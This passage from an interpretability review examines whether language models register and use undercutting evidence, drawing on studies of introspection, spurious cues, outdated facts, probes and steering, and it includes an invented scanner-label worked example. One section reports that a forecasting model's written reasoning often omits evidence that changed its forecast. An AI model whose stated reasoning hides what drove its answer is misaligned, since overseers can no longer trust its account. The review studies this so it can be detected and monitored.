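On Sturgeon's account, undercutting depends on a reasoner's view of where its own beliefs came from, so evidence that language models monitor their beliefs would bear on whether they can meet his condition. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* that there is preliminary evidence of such monitoring.

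They gave Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B wrong answers to factual questions, for example that Fiat made the Infiniti QX (Nissan makes it), and then asked the questions. As each model reasoned in writing, they copied its activations into another prompt, which asked the model to describe what the activations represented. Their measure of which belief dominates is how often the descriptions mentioned the right answer minus how often they mentioned the wrong one, so positive values favour the right answer. The table gives medians.

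| What the prompt adds | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Both models responded only weakly to the source's reliability. With the neutral mention as the baseline, the Reddit post had about three-quarters of the encyclopedia's effect in each model. Similarly, worthless sources kept much of their influence in the hint experiments. An anonymous post is not quite worthless, so these results concern partial undercutting at most.

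The measure can't show how reliability had its effect, because the difference falls whether the wrong answer becomes easier to read or the right one becomes harder to read. The activations may also partly reflect which answer the model was already writing about, because Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took them while it was writing.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues based their claim about monitoring on a separate test. They sorted the strength of each belief into low, medium and high, showed the models 30 prompts with these labels, without explaining them, and asked the models to label new prompts. On the factual questions, the models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers took this as a sign that the models could read their own internal states.

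In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) replied that the labels can be predicted without access to those states. They trained simple classifiers on the vectors for two names from each item, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer of the model had processed them. The classifiers did not receive the question, the source or any sign that the prompt contained a false claim. They predicted the correct label 48% to 57% of the time, matching or beating the models. Singh and colleagues suggest that the labels may largely reflect how common the names are.

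The classifiers learned from many more examples than the 30 the models saw, so comparing their accuracy is not quite fair. Even so, a model could do well on this test by using the names alone.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had also changed the model's internal state while leaving the text the same. When they injected an activation that represented the wrong answer, Gemma labelled the wrong belief "high" 47% of the time instead of 17%. Singh and colleagues answer that the injection would also disturb an ordinary calculation based on the names, so it doesn't show that the model was observing its own state.

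Singh and colleagues' reply is itself an undercutter, because it removes the support that the labelling test seemed to provide for the claim that models can monitor their beliefs. It gives no reason to think that they can't, and Singh and colleagues don't conclude that. The reply also doesn't challenge the effect of source reliability, since a model can respond to the word "encyclopedia" without monitoring anything.

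Singh and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish a change to their activations from a prompt instruction that pushed them towards the same concept. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance when choosing between these two causes and no intervention. Asking a model what influenced its answer is therefore unlikely to replace measuring its internal state.

### The missing experiment

A limited search of preprints found no experiment that compares a model's internal states for undercutters and rebutters matched for strength, though one may exist. Pradhan and Goley came closest, since their chats contained both impossible statistics and contrary sources. But they did not match the two for strength, and the models they probed mostly failed to act on the impossible statistics.

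Matching the defeaters' effects on the answer is essential because a defeater that changes the answer more will probably also change the activations more. A researcher could write an undercutter and a rebutter for each of several hundred stories, and adjust their strength until both moved the model's log-odds by the same amount. Reversing the cue, as in the crossed design, would then show at every layer whether each defeater changed the slope or the level. Ding's results suggest measuring these changes both at the answer and at the positions between the cue and the answer, and blocking attention from each group of positions in turn. If the undercutter worked by redirecting attention, QK attributions could help trace how.

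Existing benchmarks could supply some of the material. Deveci and colleagues can generate unlimited new problems in which a program has verified the kind of attack, although a researcher would have to translate them into ordinary language so that the notation doesn't reveal the kind. The conversations that Sadhu and colleagues generate have a verified answer after every new fact, so a researcher could compare activations just before and after a defeater arrives, though the scoring of these conversations would need a separate label for conclusions that are only undercut. The researcher would also have to exclude stories in which the model ignores the undercutter, because a rebutter matched to it would also have no effect.

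## Spotting spurious and brittle reasoning

A spurious cue predicts the right answer in a model's training data but doesn't bear on the question. Suppose a hospital keeps one of its two scanners in the emergency department, where most of its pneumonia patients arrive. A model trained on the hospital's records can learn to treat that scanner's name as a sign of pneumonia. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) notes that models relying too much on such shortcuts can be accurate on average yet do no better than guessing where the correlation is missing or reversed.

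Reasoning is brittle if it gives right answers but stops doing so when an irrelevant condition changes. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, found that adding an unverified claim about another source's answer could make a model abandon a correct answer. They don't treat every such change as irrational, since another person's answer can be evidence. Whether a condition is irrelevant may depend on what else is in the model's input, including any defeaters.

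If the model is moved to a hospital that assigns patients to scanners at random, information about the random assignment undercuts the scanner's name as evidence of pneumonia. A model that responds by removing the name's influence on its diagnosis can't be misled by the name wherever that information applies, while a model that only outweighs the name is protected as long as the opposing signal is present, points the right way and is strong enough.

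A model fully discounts a cue only if it also stops treating the cue's absence as evidence. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a skin-lesion classifier that had learned to associate coloured patches in the images with benign lesions. Standard debiasing reduced its reliance on the patches, but the model still treated their absence as a sign of malignancy. It therefore failed on malignant lesions when the researchers inserted patches into the images.

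### Four failures

A model that receives an undercutter for a spurious cue can go wrong in at least four ways.

A model may never register the defeater. The cue then influences the answer as much as it would have without the defeater, and neither probes nor interventions reveal any response to the defeater's meaning. Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats were close to this case, since probes revealed no general representation of impossible statistics when several sources were present.

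Or the model may represent the defeater but not use it. Here too, the cue affects the answer as strongly as it would without the defeater, but the activations differ between files with the defeater and files with a similar but irrelevant note. We can't distinguish this failure from the previous one by the answers alone. For example, either failure could explain why the small models in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* followed worthless hints.

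The model may also counterbalance the cue's effect instead of cancelling it. A fixed counterweight is visible in the answers when the cue is missing or reversed, but one that adapts to the cue may be visible only inside the model, as an opposing effect in later layers.

Trained models contain components that push against a signal and adjust to its strength, even when no evidence is being defeated. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers weakened these neurons' signal in steps and measured what other components contributed. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 52 moved against it in proportion to its remaining strength. As the researchers weakened and then reversed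 the main signal, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from opposing the verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9.

A researcher can therefore look for counterbalancing by weakening the cue's effect and checking whether another component's opposing effect also weakens. To tell whether the defeater caused that opposition, the researcher must also test files without the defeater, since the component may oppose the cue in those too. Ahmad and colleagues also confirmed the proportional pattern only within the normal range of activations, so the component might not fully offset an unusually strong cue.

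Finally, the defeater may weaken evidence it should not affect. For example, Llama-3.1-8B changed its conclusions in the *DeReLab* conversations after reading facts about an unrelated category.

Training can make a model discount cues too broadly. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used four methods to train two models to give the same answer with or without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". On questions that the models got wrong without a hint, hints that named the right answer lost about as much influence as hints that named another wrong one.

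About a fifth of the training hints were right, which is roughly what guessing would achieve, and a model should ignore a guesser's hints whichever answer they point to. Discounting hints becomes a fault when the model does the same to someone who usually knows the answer. The discount was also too narrow, because all the training hints came before the question. Among hints that had originally been about equally influential, one method removed 82% of Llama-3.1-8B's harmful hint-following when the hint came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. The model still used the attention heads that normally carry hints to the answer. Resetting those heads corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers.

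### Facts that have lapsed

The year in a question can undercut a model's evidence. Suppose a model learned in 2022 that Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania. A question about 2024 gives it reason to doubt that he still is, without suggesting who else might be governor. In *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), Llama-2 still answered "Wolf" to such a question.

This study, from May 2026, tested six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. A probe separated facts that had changed since a model's training from those that hadn't, scoring 0.83 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. Methods for detecting uncertainty or signs of a wrong answer averaged 0.49 to 0.57, so they would be little help in finding outdated answers.

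The answers hardly depended on this kind of signal. When Elbadry and colleagues erased a direction that separated outdated answers from correct ones, none of 300 answers from Llama-2 changed, and 4% to 9% changed in three other models. When they instead added a large vector along the same direction, the outdated answer's score fell in all five models they tested and the current office-holder's score rose, though only slightly in two models. They conclude that the models encode the signal but that the mechanism that extracts the answer does not normally use it. This fits the case where a model represents a defeater but does not use it to answer.

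The meaning of the signal is less clear. A model whose training ended in September 2022 can't have learned who took office in 2023, so the probe isn't detecting knowledge of the change. Elbadry and colleagues think the direction they added represents competition between possible officeholders, and adding it had similar effects on facts that had not changed. The signal may therefore be closer to general doubt than to recognition that a particular fact is out of date.

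They also tested pairs of models on identical questions about changes that happened after the older model's training cut-off but before the newer model's. The older model's probe almost always gave the higher score, which they take to rule out question wording as the explanation. But each model had its own probe, trained on its own labels, so the two probes could have learned different cut-off years. Training the probes only on questions about years after each model's cut-off reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

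The erasure test also has a gap, because it erased a direction computed by subtracting one average activation from another, not the direction the probe used. The probe's signal may therefore have had effects that the test missed. The study is still good evidence that a signal can track lapsed facts closely while a related direction has little effect on the answers, but it is weaker evidence that the models represented a reason to distrust what they had learned.

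### Influence that the written reasoning omits

In July 2026, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions which evidence the model relied on and which it set aside. Their paper, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events from news articles. They removed one article at a time and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the originals.

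Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those, the reasoning changed no more than it does when the model answers the same prompt again, so a reader would have no sign that the missing article had mattered.

Sarfati and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a forecast would be correct. In the 107 cases, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across all their experiments, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the size of the forecast's shift. The correlation was 0.22 for changes in the written reasoning, measured on the removals alone.

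The probe measures something like confidence and does not identify the article responsible for a shift. The researchers knew which article mattered only because they had removed it. Each forecast was an average of only three sampled answers, so some of the 107 shifts may be due to chance, and the probe may have tracked those too.

The model omitted influential evidence from its reasoning much less often when the researchers added a fabricated article. It adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. Written reasoning is therefore sometimes informative, but evidence that it leaves out may still have influenced the answer.

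None of these articles was discredited, but the same method could test undercutting. If the model is told that the newspaper retracted an article because its reporter invented the sources, its forecast should match the one it makes without the article. Any gap between the two forecasts is residue, like the residue Ding measured after corrections. The gap may remain even if the model writes "I will disregard this article."

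### A worked example: the scanner label

The numbers in this example are invented. A language model reads patient records and estimates the probability of pneumonia. In its training data, the name of scanner A had a likelihood ratio of 9 for pneumonia and the name of scanner B had a ratio of 1/9, and the model has learned this. A hospital that assigns patients to scanners at random then starts using the model, and every record there includes a note saying that the assignment was random.

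For a patient whose other findings are neutral, the log-odds of pneumonia should now be 0 whichever scanner the record lists. A shadow on the lung, with a likelihood ratio of 4, should still add 1.39 to the log-odds. The researchers prepare four versions of each record, all including the note. The table gives the log-odds expected under each diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Scanner A | Scanner B | No scanner named | No scanner named, shadow on lung |
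|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label cancelled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Note never registered | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Note registered but unused | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Fixed counterweight | 0 | −4.39 | −2.20 | −0.81 |
| Counterweight that matches the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Note spreads to other evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's answers alone can identify a fixed counterweight or a note that spreads. Internal readings are needed to tell whether the model registered a note it didn't use, and to distinguish real cancellation from a counterweight that always matches the label.

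The next table gives three measurements. The first is the score of a probe that separates records with the note from records with a similar note saying that the hospital assigns parking spaces at random. The second is the label's slope, as in the earlier regression, which here is half the difference between the log-odds for scanner A and scanner B. For simplicity, the slopes in the middle layers are on the same scale as the final answer. The third, in the last column, is the log-odds for scanner A after the researchers halve the label's push and hold any opposing components at their previous values.

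| Diagnosis | Probe score | Slope in middle layers | Slope in last layer | Scanner A after halving the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label cancelled | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterweight that matches the label | 0.95 | 2.20 | 0 | −1.10 |
| Note never registered | 0.50 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Note registered but unused | 0.95 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

Suppose the model's answers are 1.95 for scanner A, −1.95 for scanner B, 0 with no scanner named and 1.39 with the shadow. The note has reduced the label's effect by only about a tenth, and there is no sign of a fixed counterweight or of spreading. The probe scores 0.94, so the model seems to encode the note but barely use it.

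To check, the researchers strengthen the signal the probe found. The slope falls to 0.30, while the shadow still adds 1.39. Later layers can therefore use this signal, when it is strong enough, to cancel the label. If strengthening it had lowered the log-odds equally for both scanners, the signal would have acted as a rebutter.

The developers then retrain the model on records from scanner A, with the note and the correct diagnoses, because doctors have complained only about false alarms from that scanner. The log-odds for scanner A fall to 0 and the complaints stop. But scanner B now gives −3.90, and a record that names no scanner gives −1.95. The training has added −1.95 to the log-odds for every record and left the effect of the scanner label unchanged. A patient with a shadow on the lung should have an 80% probability of pneumonia, but if that patient is scanned on B, the model's estimate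 is about 8%.

A second round of training, on records from both scanners, brings all four versions to the right values. If the slope is now close to 0 in every layer where the researchers can read it, and halving the label's push changes nothing, the evidence favours cancellation. If the slope is still 1.95 in the middle layers and disappears only in later layers, the model is counterbalancing. It could then fail on a record that names the scanner three times, in the header, the report and the billing entry, because the repeated label might push harder than the counterweight can offset.

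### Are tests of the answers enough?

Most of the scanner diagnosis came from the answers, so one could object that the internal readings add little. Behavioural tests can find shortcuts that don't show up in ordinary accuracy figures. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes classifiers trained to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the angle of the X-ray predicted the diagnosis to varying degrees. The researchers generated a second version of each test image, as if taken from a different angle. The more strongly angle predicted diagnosis in the training data, the more often the new angle changed the classifier's prediction. An ordinary alteration of the image showed no such trend.

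This kind of test works when someone knows which cue to vary. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out that people who analyse a deployed model often don't know the spurious attribute and may have no access to the training process. The paper looks for candidate attributes inside the model by breaking activations down into separate concepts. A finite set of tests may also miss the conditions in which a well-matched counterweight fails.

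For a known cue, though, testing the answers should come first, because it takes less work and measures what matters to the patient. If the scanner's name is uninformative, the hospital can simply delete it from the records. That won't work if the scanner leaves traces throughout an image, or if its name is informative at only some of the hospitals that use the model.

### A defeater that does no work

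A probe may also find a defeater that has no effect on the answer. In the scanner example, the probe gave the same score whether the model ignored the note or used it to cancel the label.

Acting on the results of a screening method without testing them causally can waste effort or do damage. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an experiment on a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive. An initial screening flagged eight features as possible shortcuts, but causal tests found that none of them drove the classifier's decisions. When the researchers tried to remove the classifier's reliance on these features anyway, its accuracy on other datasets mostly stayed the same or fell. One method, which erased everything the classifier represented about sentiment along with the supposed shortcuts, reduced its accuracy on film reviews from 92% to 72%.

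Interventions partly meet the objection because they test whether a signal changes the answer. But erasing a signal may have no effect because another component compensates, and strengthening it far beyond its normal size may produce an effect it never has in ordinary use.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

Correctly diagnosing a model's error doesn't fix it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (March 2026) tried to correct a model's errors using information from its own activations. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, had to spot medical emergencies in 400 patient cases, 144 of which were real hazards. It flagged 65 of the 144 (45%), although a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with a score of 0.98.

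Basu and colleagues tried three interventions on Qwen and one on Steerling-8B, a model built around concepts that people can inspect and adjust. The table gives the best reported result for each Qwen intervention. For Steerling-8B, it gives the result for the setting they compared with changes to random concepts.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
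| Adjusting hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Fixing 20 hazard-related features at high values | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing the state at layer 22 towards that of detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Pushing the state at layer 23 in the same way, more strongly | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

In Steerling-8B, adjusting random concepts worked no worse. The best method for Qwen left three-quarters of the misses uncorrected.

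These figures probably overstate the gap between what the model encoded and what it did. The keyword program that scored the answers overlooked phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program raised Qwen's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%, so Qwen may have caught about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed.

The probe may also have relied on a spurious cue, the style of the text. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only whether a doctor had written the case would score 0.83, so style could explain part of the actual probe's 0.98, but not all of it.

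The main point still holds despite these problems, because a signal that predicts the right answer doesn't necessarily provide a way to produce it. But other attempts at repair have gone better. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined seven categories of image in which models were known to rely on spurious features. It traced one image from each category, identified the spurious feature and removed it. This reduced the model's reliance on the feature almost as well as an existing debiasing method. Removing a single harmful feature may be easier than making a model use information it had been ignoring.

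The layer at which a repair is made also matters. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied image classifiers that used cues such as the background behind a bird. They ran each image with and without the cue, then replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the version without it, one layer at a time. This removed most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, because by then the cue's influence had spread to other parts of the image. A correction near the output can therefore change the answer while the model still depends on the cue.

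In language models, changing the prompt can work better than changing the activations. Restating the correct assignment near the question nearly eliminated the errors that Karim and colleagues studied in Qwen2.5-3B, though it failed for Llama-3.2-3B on a harder version of the task at the longest distance. This method also required knowing which assignment was correct. That is less of a problem for an undercutter, because a prompt can restate that a hospital assigns scanners at random without anyone knowing whether the patient has pneumonia.

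A fault may be worth detecting even if nobody can repair it. Basu and colleagues suggest using probes as independent monitors that refer doubtful cases to a person. In the scanner example, the hospital could do this without a probe. It could run each record twice, changing the scanner's name the second time, and send the record to a doctor if the two estimates differ. A probe would be more useful for cues that nobody had thought to swap, but someone would first have to show that it works on them.
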